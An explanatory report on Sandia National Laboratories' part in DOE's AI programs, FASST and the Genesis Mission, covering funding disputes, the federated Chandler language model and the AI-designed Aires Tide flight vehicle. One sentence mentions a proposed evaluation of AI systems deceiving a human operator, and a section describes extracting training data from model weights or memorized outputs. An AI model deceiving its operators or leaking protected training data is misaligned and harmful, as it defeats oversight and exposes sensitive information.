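# Sandia National Laboratories in the Department of Energy's AI programs: FASST, the AI testbeds and the Genesis Mission

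## Sandia's place in DOE's AI programs, from FASST to the Genesis Mission

Sandia National Laboratories is a US Department of Energy (DOE) research and engineering center that works mainly on nuclear weapons. Its main site is in Albuquerque, New Mexico, with a second in Livermore, California. A Honeywell subsidiary runs it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Since 2024 Sandia has taken part in two efforts to use AI across DOE's 17 national laboratories. The first, FASST, was a proposal from the last year of the Biden administration. President Trump launched the current program, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025.

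Defenders of these programs argue that the laboratories should build their own AI models, that AI makes their science and engineering much faster, and that they are well placed to test companies' models. Sandia is an interesting case because it is unusual even among DOE laboratories.

NNSA has three research laboratories, known as the "tri-labs". Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosive. Sandia engineers most of the weapon's other parts, including the electronics that arm and fire it, the neutron generators that help start the chain reaction, and the safety devices that prevent an accidental detonation. Sandia also makes sure that all the parts work together inside a bomb or missile. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten other laboratories, including Argonne and Oak Ridge. They do mostly open research, and several run particle accelerators or X-ray sources that outside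 scientists can book.

The difference matters for AI because it is partly a difference in data. A large X-ray source produces more images than people can examine. A weapons engineer often has only a few expensive tests to work from, many of them classified, and needs an answer that will remain reliable for decades. NNSA acknowledged this in its plan for machine learning, which called for methods that work with sparse data and meet tighter accuracy limits than industry or universities usually face.

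### FASST

DOE announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) on May 8, 2024, at an AI trade fair where, according to Sandia's AI web page, ten national laboratories shared a booth. Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, explained the reasoning in a set of slides from that month, *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*. He expected AI to drive most technical and economic competition soon. American companies led in consumer products, but he did not expect them to meet DOE's scientific and security needs on their own. He argued that the government had concentrated on limiting AI's risks and had spent too little on building AI for public purposes. He also argued that regulators would need expertise from outside the industry they regulated, which DOE could supply as a "trusted neutral party".

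The resulting plan was for DOE to train foundation models, large models that users can adapt to many tasks, on its fastest supercomputers. Some would serve open science and others national security, and laboratories would then tune them for particular jobs. Stevens outlined eleven models by field, including ones for nuclear security, manufacturing, smart grids, environmental science and carbon management.

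A roadmap for FASST came out on July 16. FedScoop's *Energy highlights roadmap for FASST AI program* lists its four parts as data sets fit for training AI, computers to train it on, trustworthy models, and applications. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on the field, commented "whatever that means" on the term "AI-ready" data and thought AI governance was the most compelling part of the pitch.

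Six days before the roadmap, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski had introduced a bill to authorize the program. *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) reported that the bill would provide $2.4 billion a year. Over the five-year term reported by Utility Dive, that would total $12 billion. An authorization only permits a program and sets its budget, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

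FASST got neither from this bill. On November 21, 2024, Manchin's committee sent the full Senate a rewritten version, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). It kept the four parts and the plan for at least eight AI research centers at national laboratories, and it called for at least 500 new researchers. The July text had included at least $30 million a year for each center, but the November text gives no figure for the centers or for FASST as a whole. It authorizes spending only for screening foreign visitors to the laboratories.

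FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists no recorded vote on the bill and no action after that day, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A smaller bill from September 2024, worth $300 million a year according to the machine-written summary in AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), also lapsed. In November 2024, Lockwood could not give a schedule for FASST "because it is not funded".

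In late March 2025, after the bill had died, Sandia's AI page still described the laboratory's partnerships as support for FASST. By February 2026 Sandia had replaced the name with "DOE's AI initiatives". That wording was still there in June, though by then Sandia had also changed "trusted AI" to "secure AI". The edits are consistent with Sandia's work continuing while the DOE program changed names, but they are weak evidence, because the page may simply have been out of date in 2025.

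### The Genesis Mission

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. Its text, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gives the Energy Secretary the job of running the mission within DOE. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, coordinates the other agencies. The order has a short clock:

- Within 60 days, the Secretary had to propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges.
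- Within 90 days, the Secretary had to list the computers available to the mission, including those of companies.
- Within 120 days, the Secretary had to pick the first data sets and models and plan how to bring in more.
- Within 240 days, the Secretary had to review which laboratories could let AI direct experiments and manufacturing.
- Within 270 days, which meant by August 21, 2026, the Secretary had to try to show a first working version of the shared platform on at least one challenge.
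- A progress report to the president falls due every year.

The mission's best-known goal comes from DOE, not the order. DOE's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) promised to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. In the same release, Kratsios spoke of doubling "the pace of discovery". By July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described the goal as doubling research "output". These are different quantities. A country can double its output by spending twice as much, without raising productivity. None of the three texts names a measure or a starting year, so it's hard to see how anyone could show in 2035 whether the mission had succeeded.

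In slides from March 2026, the Department of Energy divided work on the Genesis platform among three groups. The Transformational AI Models Consortium writes software that many projects can reuse, including tools for preparing data, evaluating models and coordinating AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a series of steps). The American Science Cloud gives researchers access to computers, data and models through one interface. The third group is a set of teams funded by NNSA, and the slides give no detail about them. The cloud's first infrastructure partners include more than a dozen laboratories and facilities, but none of NNSA's three laboratories (Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore). Sandia's absence therefore probably reflects which office funds which work, more than anything about Sandia itself.

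The 26 challenges that DOE announced in February 2026 show the same split. Some have numerical targets, such as making decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster. DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* also calls for putting nuclear plants on a schedule at least twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. Seventeen of the 26 challenges appear as topics in DOE's main call for proposals. Of the other nine, one is on buildings and eight are on nuclear weapons, nuclear materials and nuclear research, such as "Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence". NNSA handles the security challenges through a separate mechanism, so the work closest to Sandia's main job is largely outside the competition that outsiders can follow.

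In July the White House added a challenge even closer to Sandia's work. NNSA and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) are to combine simulation with AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components.

Genesis's approach to data is mostly the same as FASST's. Both programs begin with DOE's scientific records and a plan to clean them up for training. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs Genesis, said a year into the mission that a huge amount of that work remained. FASST also included applications, but the choice of applications has shifted. Stevens had proposed models for clean energy, environmental science and carbon management, while none of the titles of Genesis's 26 challenges mentions climate, carbon, wind or solar power.

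Plans for computing and models changed more between FASST and Genesis. FASST's planners wanted partnerships with industry, but the Senate committee's bill focused on machines that DOE would buy and develop. Genesis has included commercial clouds and company hardware in its platform from the start, and DOE's new AI computers Lux, Equinox and Solstice are joint ventures with AMD, Nvidia or Oracle. The bill defined frontier AI to include systems with more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and directed DOE to develop "best-in-class" foundation models. The Genesis order calls for foundation models in particular scientific fields and for AI agents, which the bill does not mention.

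The Senate's FASST bill would have created a program to evaluate the dangers of AI systems, from helping with nuclear weapons information to deceiving a human operator. The Genesis order covers cybersecurity and user vetting in some detail, but it has no provision for testing what AI models could help someone do. It leaves DOE to decide whether to do the kind of evaluation that FASST's backers wanted written into law. DOE's platform teams do include one for model evaluation and one for safety and security, and the government tests companies' models for such dangers through a separate interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

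### The money and the dispute over it

The clearest new funding came before the Genesis Mission order, in the July 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The law appropriated $150 million for DOE to prepare scientific data and support self-improving AI models, and another $115 million for AI in NNSA's nuclear security missions.

In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million in awards, mostly to national laboratories. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that $30 million went to Argonne for the models consortium and $40 million to four laboratories for the science cloud. Both projects match purposes in the budget law, so the $320 million probably includes some of the $150 million, and adding the two would count that money twice.

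The call for proposals followed in March 2026, with $293 million from six DOE offices. It offered small awards of $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months and large ones of $6 million to $15 million over three years. DOE picked 278 projects in July and 18 more in October, and its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297. If all of them come out of the $293 million, at most about 26 can be large awards, and the rest are nine-month trials of whether AI helps with a given piece of research.

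The largest figures are the least informative because they combine different kinds of support. In July the White House announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, covering research awards, data sets and the use of facilities. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, put industry's contribution at $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and tokens, the units companies use to meter model use.

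| Source of funds | Sum | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Budget law, July 2025 | $150 million, plus $115 million for NNSA | New appropriation |
| DOE awards, December 2025 | $320 million | Existing funds by Lockwood's account; probably overlaps with the budget law |
| DOE call, March 2026 | $293 million | Existing funds by Lockwood's account |
| Agency commitments, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Mixed; the White House did not separate new money from old |
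| Industry pledges, by November 2026 | $2.5 billion | In kind |

Some critics conclude from numbers like these that Genesis puts a new label on money DOE already had. Lockwood calls it "a redirection of DOE resources" and says that neither the December awards nor the March call was new investment. This seems mostly right. As AIP noted at the time, the order commits no funding, and much of what it requires is "subject to available appropriations". The main exception is the 2025 budget law, which Congress passed four months before Genesis existed.

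The other charge is that DOE is taking money away from other research to pay for Genesis. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported on November 20 that Gil had "pushed back" on reports of his office diverting research funds. Whether he is right depends on what counts as diversion. An office with a fixed budget that runs an AI competition has less left for its ordinary grants, but the winners are still studying fusion, materials or the grid, and some of them would have won DOE money anyway. Settling the question would require comparing each office's grants before and after Genesis, field by field. If AI does make research much more productive, moving money toward it is good management, so much of the dispute depends on whether the promised speedups are real.

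The budgets around the mission make the suspicion understandable, though. Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) reports the complaint that the administration's research goals are hard to square with its cuts to science agencies. Liu's *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (2026) makes a similar point about the agencies that lead on AI.

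In November 2026, Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was keeping the Genesis Mission from having as large an effect as it should. Both chambers of Congress had by then rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027. A Senate draft would instead cap Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, which would limit their spending on the mission without giving it its own budget. DOE is running on 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that expires on December 11. Gil also wants a law that would make Genesis permanent, the step at which FASST failed.

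No useful figure for Sandia's share is public. DOE's March slides don't give one, and the NNSA teams and challenges, where most of Sandia's part probably lies, are outside the main call. Jen Gaudioso is Sandia's program manager for Genesis, Patrick Hylton is chief of staff, and Siva Rajamanickam is national co-lead for infrastructure. The laboratory also leads six projects. In Sandia Lab News' *DOE launches Genesis Mission to transform American science and innovation*, Sandia described its contribution as AI for grid monitoring, for checking the condition of stockpiled weapons and for manufacturing, along with two computers: Hala Point, whose design imitates the brain, and Kingfisher, a cluster from the chipmaker Cerebras.

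## The claim that the laboratories should build their own AI models

Sandia made its case to Congress on June 4, 2024, less than a month after DOE announced FASST. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, Gaudioso (2024) named three tests that Sandia uses to choose AI work: whether the laboratory has, or could build, technical strength in the area; whether NNSA or another agency has a strong need for the result; and whether industry is unlikely to supply the tool.

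The third test matters most for AI models. AI companies have far more money for this work than Sandia does, so if one of them will sell a good enough model, needing a model is a reason for Sandia to buy one rather than build one.

Siva Rajamanickam, who leads Sandia's project to train a language model with the other two NNSA laboratories, thinks industry can't supply the model they need. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, he said that commercial models "often fall short in their response to NNSA mission-relevant queries" because the specialized data is held inside the laboratories. The laboratories also restrict what they share with each other, so none of them can train a model on all the data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing programs at NNSA, argued in the same article that the agency needs a lasting ability to train and retrain models on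 its classified data, because a single finished model would become outdated.

Another argument concerns simulation. In the CSIS think-tank analysis *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz points out that the laboratories' supercomputers can model nuclear reactions and aging materials at scales unmatched elsewhere. These simulations create data that no company could collect.

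A company's model therefore probably lacks knowledge the laboratories have. Whether the laboratories should train their own is a separate question, and the best public evidence on it is a model called Chandler.

### How Chandler works

Sandia led the Chandler project with Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and announced a prototype in December 2025. The team named the project after a city in Arizona that it chose as a symbolic midpoint between the three laboratories. Sandia's *ASC Federated Models* states that the goal is generative AI for nuclear deterrence work, where modernizing a weapon can take more than a decade.

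The project uses federated training, which lets several sites train one model without pooling their documents. It goes like this:

1. Every site loads the same starting model. Chandler's first versions started from Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own documents. The copy predicts the next piece of text over and over, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to reduce the errors.
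3. Each site sends its adjusted weights to a server. The documents stay where they are.
4. The server merges the three sets of weights into one model and sends it back.
5. The sites start again from the merged model. Sandia's timed runs went through eight rounds.

Sandia's team described using swarm learning in a September 2025 talk, according to a summary published by NVIDIA (2025). In swarm learning, the sites exchange weights directly and one of them, picked at random, does the merging. That site has to hold several copies of the model in memory, so for larger models Sandia switched to federated averaging, in which a central server does the merging, according to *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026).

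Kim (2024) gives the standard formula for federated averaging. For three sites, each weight in the merged model is

w = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + (n₃/n) × w₃

where w₁ is the first site's value for that weight, n₁ is how much data the first site has, and n is the total across all sites.

Suppose three sites hold 600, 300 and 100 documents. After a round of training, their values for one particular weight are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90. The merged value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.90, which is 0.51. A plain average would give 0.60, because the site with a tenth of the documents would count as much as each of the others. The server does this for every weight in the model, up to 70 billion of them in Chandler's case.

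Carlson's slides name the method but do not give the shares that Sandia assigned to each laboratory. The missing shares hardly matter for the public tests, since the three sites had nearly equal amounts of text and the formula reduces to a plain average. They would matter for the laboratories' own documents, which Carlson describes as unevenly spread. The merged model might barely reflect a laboratory's small but important collection.

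### What Sandia measured

Carlson's presentation is the fullest public account of the results. The team used Llama 3 models with 1 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and later added Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. All the work so far has been on text.

The first of two data sets contained about 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of scientific papers posted since January 2024 on arXiv, a public website. These papers were new to Llama 3, whose training data ends in December 2023. The second contained the laboratories' own documents, including an initial share of about 150 million tokens from Sandia.

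The published timings are for the arXiv papers. Each run made two passes through the text, on AMD or Nvidia chips at the laboratories.

| Model size | All the papers at one site | Sandia's third only | Federated across three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion | 38 hours | 12 hours | Unfinished |

(The 70-billion model took less time than the 8-billion one because it ran on 64 chips instead of 4.)

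Federated training took 28 hours and the single-site run took 45, but the federated run used three sites at once. Without overhead, it would have taken about as long as Sandia's third of the work alone, or 15 hours. The other 13 hours went on things like transferring weights, waiting for the slowest site and, as Carlson notes, queueing for a supercomputer. That overhead seems tolerable if the documents can't move, though it was proportionally higher for the larger of the two models.

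Memory was the first obstacle, because the merging happens on shared login computers. Carlson puts the size of a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model at about 130 gigabytes. (The slides label this as 32-bit precision, but 70 billion 32-bit numbers would need 280 gigabytes, so the figure probably refers to 16-bit.) Sandia worked with Nvidia and others to shrink the messages and stream the weights from files, and Carlson no longer considers memory a bottleneck. Keeping the sites synchronized is still a problem. The server and the sites are busy for only a small part of a run but have to stay in constant contact, which causes failures at large scale.

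The slides don't show how good the model is. Carlson explains that the team chose the arXiv papers so that it could compare the federated model's quality with that of one trained on all the data in one place, but the slides give no scores for that comparison. They report that the model improved when the team added reinforcement learning, with another language model judging the answers, but don't say by how much. In May 2026 Rajamanickam presented the work at a trade fair in Washington, where Sandia was showing "mission-ready" AI, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026). Sandia may well have internal results that justify the phrase.

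A separate project at Argonne did publish figures on its model's quality. In *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on public chemistry problems, with a different kind of problem on each of four DOE supercomputers. Test loss, which is lower when the model predicts the right answers better, fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and the merged model had a lower loss than every site's own copy throughout.

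This is decent evidence that merging combines what the sites have learned, but the comparison is fairly easy. Training had just specialized each site's copy toward one kind of problem, and the researchers then tested it on all of them. A model trained on the pooled data or a good commercial model would be harder to beat.

### What federated training protects

Federated training leaves the original documents where they are stored, but their contents may still leak because the model's weights retain traces of the training data. Kim warns that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates alone. Someone with access to the finished model might also get it to repeat a passage it has memorized.

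One defense is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the updates to obscure the effect of any single record. Too much noise makes the model worse. The Department of Energy's *Scalable Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Leadership-Class Systems* (2026) summarizes an Oak Ridge study in which accuracy held steady despite the noise. But Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, a team that includes Sandia staff, caution in *From Pilots to Production* (2026) that improvements to the trade-off between privacy and accuracy come from controlled settings, and that nobody has validated a way to measure leakage from shared weights in the largest real deployments. They describe the safeguards for the three NNSA laboratories as security controls and reviews before release.

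The project's purpose is also hard to reconcile with the restrictions on the documents. The summary of the 2025 talk described a model that staff could use to query scientific content without having access to the documents behind it. Sandia says it is still researching how to make sure the model understands the data without memorizing or repeating it. But if a laboratory restricts a report because of a number in it, a model that gives that number to an engineer elsewhere has disclosed the secret, even if it doesn't quote the report. A model that never does this is safer but less useful. Whatever training method they use, the laboratories have to decide how much they want to share.

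A memorandum signed for the three laboratories' computing programs allows them to exchange weights and covers how they manage the data, but the public accounts don't explain who owns the merged model or how NNSA classifies it. The cautious approach would be to classify it at least as highly as the most sensitive document any site used, and perhaps higher, since facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. If Los Alamos later wanted its documents out of the model, Sandia couldn't simply subtract their effect from averaged weights that it had since trained further, and might have to start over.

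None of the published runs used classified data. Kotevska and colleagues report that the laboratories later moved the system to classified machines, including Livermore's El Capitan, and trained models there on "proprietary data" from all three sites. They give no results from that work, so outsiders can't assess the part of Chandler that best fits Rajamanickam's argument.

### The companies' models are already there

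One can object that Chandler isn't really the laboratories' own model. Meta built the original model and wrote Torchtitan, the software that does most of the training. Nvidia supplied the federated training software and the newer starting model. Sandia and its partners contributed the data, the computers and a good deal of difficult engineering.

Meanwhile, the laboratories use commercial models heavily. In May 2024, a month before Gaudioso testified, Sandia opened SandiaAI Chat, a private copy of ChatGPT in Microsoft's cloud. Staff can ask it sensitive but unclassified questions because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI sees the conversations. Development took 27 business days, and testing took another six months. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* reports that more than 10,000 people have used the chatbot at least once, nearly everyone at Sandia with a dedicated computer.

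Commercial models have since been put to use in classified work. NNSA (2025) announced on August 28, 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos. Researchers at all three NNSA laboratories share Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), the model can now draw on some of the most closely guarded weapons research in the United States.

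This weakens Rajamanickam's argument, which Sandia published almost four months after the Venado announcement. Companies can't train their models on the laboratories' data, but the laboratories could still give those models access to it once the models are running at their sites.

The laboratories can reasonably reply that adapting models was the aim all along. Gaudioso's testimony described FASST's purpose as developing "tuned and adapted AI models", although it also mentioned training frontier foundation models. Starting from Llama saves the laboratories from paying to train a model in English and general science. DOE takes the same approach in the Genesis Mission. Its *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes agents built on the best reasoning models from American companies, alongside reasoning models tuned for DOE and NNSA.

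FASST's planners proposed training foundation models on DOE's supercomputers. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that it would be technically possible to train a language model from scratch across several sites. *Photon*, by Sani, Iacob and colleagues, describes a system built to do this. But Sandia has given no public reason to think it would be worth the cost.

The laboratories have a stronger case for building models other than language models. Carlson's team is reusing its system for Genesis to train models of partial differential equations, which describe how heat, stress and fluids behave. A company has less reason to make a model of how a weapon component responds to shock, and it doesn't have the simulations to train one. Such models pass Gaudioso's third test much more easily than a chatbot does.

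Another argument for in-house models is that a laboratory that builds its work around one company's model could lose access to it through a government decision. *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (Obis, 2026) reported that the Defense Department was phasing out Anthropic's products under a six-month deadline set by President Trump, after labeling the company a supply chain risk. Many people in government thought Anthropic's tools were better than its competitors', and military users were slow to give them up.

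This is a real advantage of Chandler. Sandia can keep its copy of Llama whatever Meta does next, and adding Nemotron showed that the system isn't tied to one company. But the advantage comes from having downloadable weights, and Sandia would have it without training the model any further. Sandia also still depends on companies for newer models. If they stopped releasing strong open models, Chandler's successors would have to start from increasingly old ones.

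### The test that would settle it

An engineer with a question about an old component could ask a model like Chandler, which was trained on the relevant reports. The engineer could also ask a current commercial model connected to a search tool that finds the reports and gives it the useful passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

Carlson argues that retrieval is of limited use here because the laboratories can't easily share the documents. That objection is fair for questions that need another laboratory's files, but much weaker when Sandia's engineers are searching Sandia's own. Retrieval also has a security advantage, because the search tool can check which reports each person may read, whereas Chandler's weights combine all of its training material and are the same for every user.

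Training might still work better, because a model trained on thousands of reports could learn the laboratories' jargon or notice a pattern that no single passage contains. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Next-Generation Infrastructure for Foundation Models* describes a federated project on medical leaflets that improved searches considerably but the chatbot's answers only marginally, though the team suspected that its evaluation partly explained the small gain.

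A proper test would give the same questions to Chandler, to the original Llama with retrieval, and to a current commercial model with retrieval, and have specialists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It should also include Chandler with retrieval, since the two methods can be combined. No one appears to have published such a test for the NNSA laboratories. Secrecy would explain the lack of a published test on weapons documents, but Sandia could run the whole comparison on the arXiv papers, which are public.

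## The claim that AI makes the laboratories' engineering and science much faster

In June 2026 NNSA announced Aires Tide, a cone-shaped flight test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI and made on a 3D printer. NNSA (2026) called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform and "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Aires Tide comes with numbers and dates that outsiders can compare, but Sandia's managers also make plenty of looser claims. At a Sandia summit on AI for nuclear deterrence in March, one of them said that solutions which used to take hours can take seconds, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia accelerates AI innovation for nuclear deterrence*.

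A vehicle like this carries sensors that record the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target. Engineers need that data to design parts that will survive the flight, so a cheap vehicle they could fly often would be valuable even if none of its design went into a weapon.

In *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), NNSA administrator Brandon Williams told a House subcommittee that the agency intends to demonstrate novel weapon systems within two years and have them ready for the military within another two. In *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), he argued that Aires Tide matters most for what the same method could do for future systems.

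### How the laboratories made it

To compare designs, an engineer normally sets up each simulation by hand, runs it, changes the shape and starts again. Daniel Turner, Sandia's lead for Aires Tide, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that this setup can take up 99% of an engineer's time, which is presumably a figure of speech. His team connected an AI model to the simulation software so that an engineer could ask for, for example, a structure that held the payload in a certain place and kept it from heating up in the atmosphere. The AI ran simulations, compared the results and gave the engineer several options.

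Rajamanickam's *Genesis Mission Platform and National Security Applications* describes the general method as a closed loop in which AI models propose something, run simulations or experiments to test it, and use the results in the next round. The Aires Tide team used AI to lay out the vehicle's internal structure, including the positions of its sensors and power lines, and to improve how it handled heat and stress. The public accounts don't give the number of designs the AI tried or explain how its best ones differed from what an engineer would have drawn.

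The team simulated heat flow and vibration on El Capitan, the Livermore supercomputer, and also used Venado at Los Alamos. SIGNAL Media lists the AI model as "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3, which was already running on Venado. Stronger models have come out since, so the same method may now achieve more than it did in Aires Tide.

The work was shared so widely that Sandia's part is hard to isolate. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists payload optimization and simulation as Livermore's contribution. Sandia printed, assembled and tested smaller versions, ran wind tunnel tests and carried out the flight tests. The Genesis infrastructure that Rajamanickam co-leads includes the AI agents behind Aires Tide. Turner said the hard part was getting all the sites to communicate and share design files, not the AI or the mechanical engineering.

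The team printed a first prototype in carbon fiber composite in January 2026. The final version is an 11-foot cone of Inconel, a heat-resistant alloy of nickel, chromium and iron. The Kansas City National Security Campus, NNSA's plant for nonnuclear parts, printed it at a Sandia manufacturing center in New Mexico, using a machine that melts metal powder with a laser, one thin layer at a time. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* explains that the machine printed the cone as seven nested pieces at the same time, and the team then separated and reassembled them. The whole structure took less than six days to print.

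That version doesn't seem to have flown. Sandia describes one drop of a half-scale vehicle, on May 19, 2026, at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army range in Utah. NNSA counts two successful drops there in May, both from 32,000 feet, and doesn't mention the smaller size. SIGNAL Media reports that the team dropped two smaller versions from a hydrogen balloon and recovered one, which is consistent with both accounts. Sandia announced that the full-size Inconel version would stand on the National Mall in Washington from June 25 as part of a fair.

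The drops were also much gentler than a weapon's flight. Even without air resistance, a fall from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 meters per second. A warhead from a long-range missile enters the atmosphere at several kilometers per second, and heating rises steeply with speed. The drops could show that the vehicle fell stably and that its sensors recorded shock and vibration, but not that it would survive reentry or measure the heat there, which is half of its stated purpose.

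### The speed and cost figures

According to Sandia, the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, instead of the usual two years or so. Dividing 24 months by five gives a factor of 4.8, not seven. A factor of seven would require the work to have taken about three and a half months or the traditional process to take almost three years. NNSA may have been counting only the manufacturing, but it published no baseline.

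The five months also ended before the balloon drops. Aerospace Testing International reported that engineers had designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle in five months, but about seven months passed between October and the May 19 drop. If the usual two years includes a flight test, the work was between three and four times as fast, which would still be a large improvement.

Work on Aires Tide began in October, before President Trump signed the Genesis Mission order on November 24. El Capitan, Venado and the OpenAI model were all in place by then. Aires Tide is therefore better evidence for the tools NNSA already had than for the platform that Genesis is building.

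The cost figure is even harder to check. Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the laboratories were "producing these vehicles in weeks, at 15 times lower costs". That sounds like the cost of making another vehicle from an existing design, but NNSA applied the same factor to developing the product. Neither gave a dollar amount or said whether the comparison included salaries, supercomputer time and the earlier prototypes. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the team has data for cost and time comparisons, but he gave no figures.

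### How much of the gain comes from AI

Aires Tide differed from a traditional vehicle in at least three ways. AI helped design it, a printer made the body, and it didn't have to meet the requirements of a production system. NNSA's figures combine the effects of all three.

3D printing alone could account for much of the gain in speed. In June 2025, five months before the Genesis order, Los Alamos flew a rocket test with a 3D-printed flight body. The Kansas City National Security Campus's *KCNSC manufactures critical payload vehicle for test rocket* doesn't mention AI. It says that companies typically forge such bodies, with long lead times, and that the printed one helped fill a gap in "timely and responsive" test vehicles.

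Simpler requirements also speed up testing. Sandia's Atrax test, which sent a new reentry vehicle up on a three-stage rocket, flew within about 18 months of receiving funding. Sandia's *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* attributes the speed partly to the vehicle not having to look like the weapon it was for, and again doesn't mention AI. Atrax measured real reentry conditions, so it was the harder test. Los Alamos has run another series of simpler rocket tests since 2021. One of its scientists told Aerospace Testing International that these can fly about every six months, while traditional launches cost much more and happen once every few years.

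A made-up example shows why the total time isn't enough to work out how much AI helped. Suppose a traditional vehicle takes eight months to design, twelve months to get a forged body and four months to assemble and test. Printing the body in one month would cut the total from 24 months to 13 without any AI. A further eight-month cut, from 13 months to five, could come from AI, simpler requirements or both. The published figures are compatible with AI saving most of those eight months or hardly any of them.

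There is still a good case that AI helped, because Turner's description is specific and plausible. Setting up simulations is slow, repetitive work, and an AI that does it overnight would let engineers compare far more designs. The benefit might be a better vehicle as much as an earlier one. Turner also claimed that the laboratories had moved faster than industry, partly because outside companies couldn't print the body at the size and speed the team needed. However, Aerospace Testing International cites a large 3D-printed fuselage from the companies Saab and Divergent.

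Developing a test vehicle faster does not necessarily produce a weapon sooner. Williams told Congress that his highest priority was restoring production capacity, because NNSA's factories lack the capability and capacity to meet expanded needs on time. AI can save at most the time a weapon's design takes, and a finished design still has to wait for plutonium, uranium parts and electronics. NNSA has also sped up production by other means, finishing the first B61-13 bomb almost a year early in May 2025, before Genesis existed. The most likely early benefit from something like Aires Tide is better data, which would let engineers change a component while changes are still cheap.

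### Sandia's Genesis projects and Agent Bayes

Sandia's science projects may eventually provide better evidence, because DOE has told the teams to evaluate whether AI helps. In July 2026 DOE chose Sandia to lead six projects in Phase I of its Genesis competition, the nine-month stage. Sandia is also a partner in 16 other Phase I projects and in one larger Phase II project, which aims to speed up the design and licensing of nuclear power plants. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* describes the six:

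- Agent Bayes will help scientists reason statistically about evidence.
- A fusion project will use digital twins, or computer replicas, to develop materials that withstand heat and radiation.
- A mining project will map critical minerals in real time during drilling.
- A fluid dynamics project will build a reusable model of complex flows, such as wind and combustion.
- A cloud physics project will use generative AI to improve how models represent the effect of airborne particles on clouds.
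- MIRACLE-AI will study the biology, chemistry and water underground that affect geothermal energy.

None of the six is about weapons. Agent Bayes is the most general because its methods could apply to almost any experiment, including tests of weapon parts.

Bayesian reasoning is a way of updating a probability when new evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

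Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a batch of seals is faulty. A test gives a warning for 80% of faulty batches and 5% of sound ones. The probability that the batch is faulty and the test gives a warning is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. The probability that the batch is sound and the test gives a warning is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. If the test gives a warning, the chance that the batch is faulty is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. A second, independent warning from an equally good test would raise it to about 97%.

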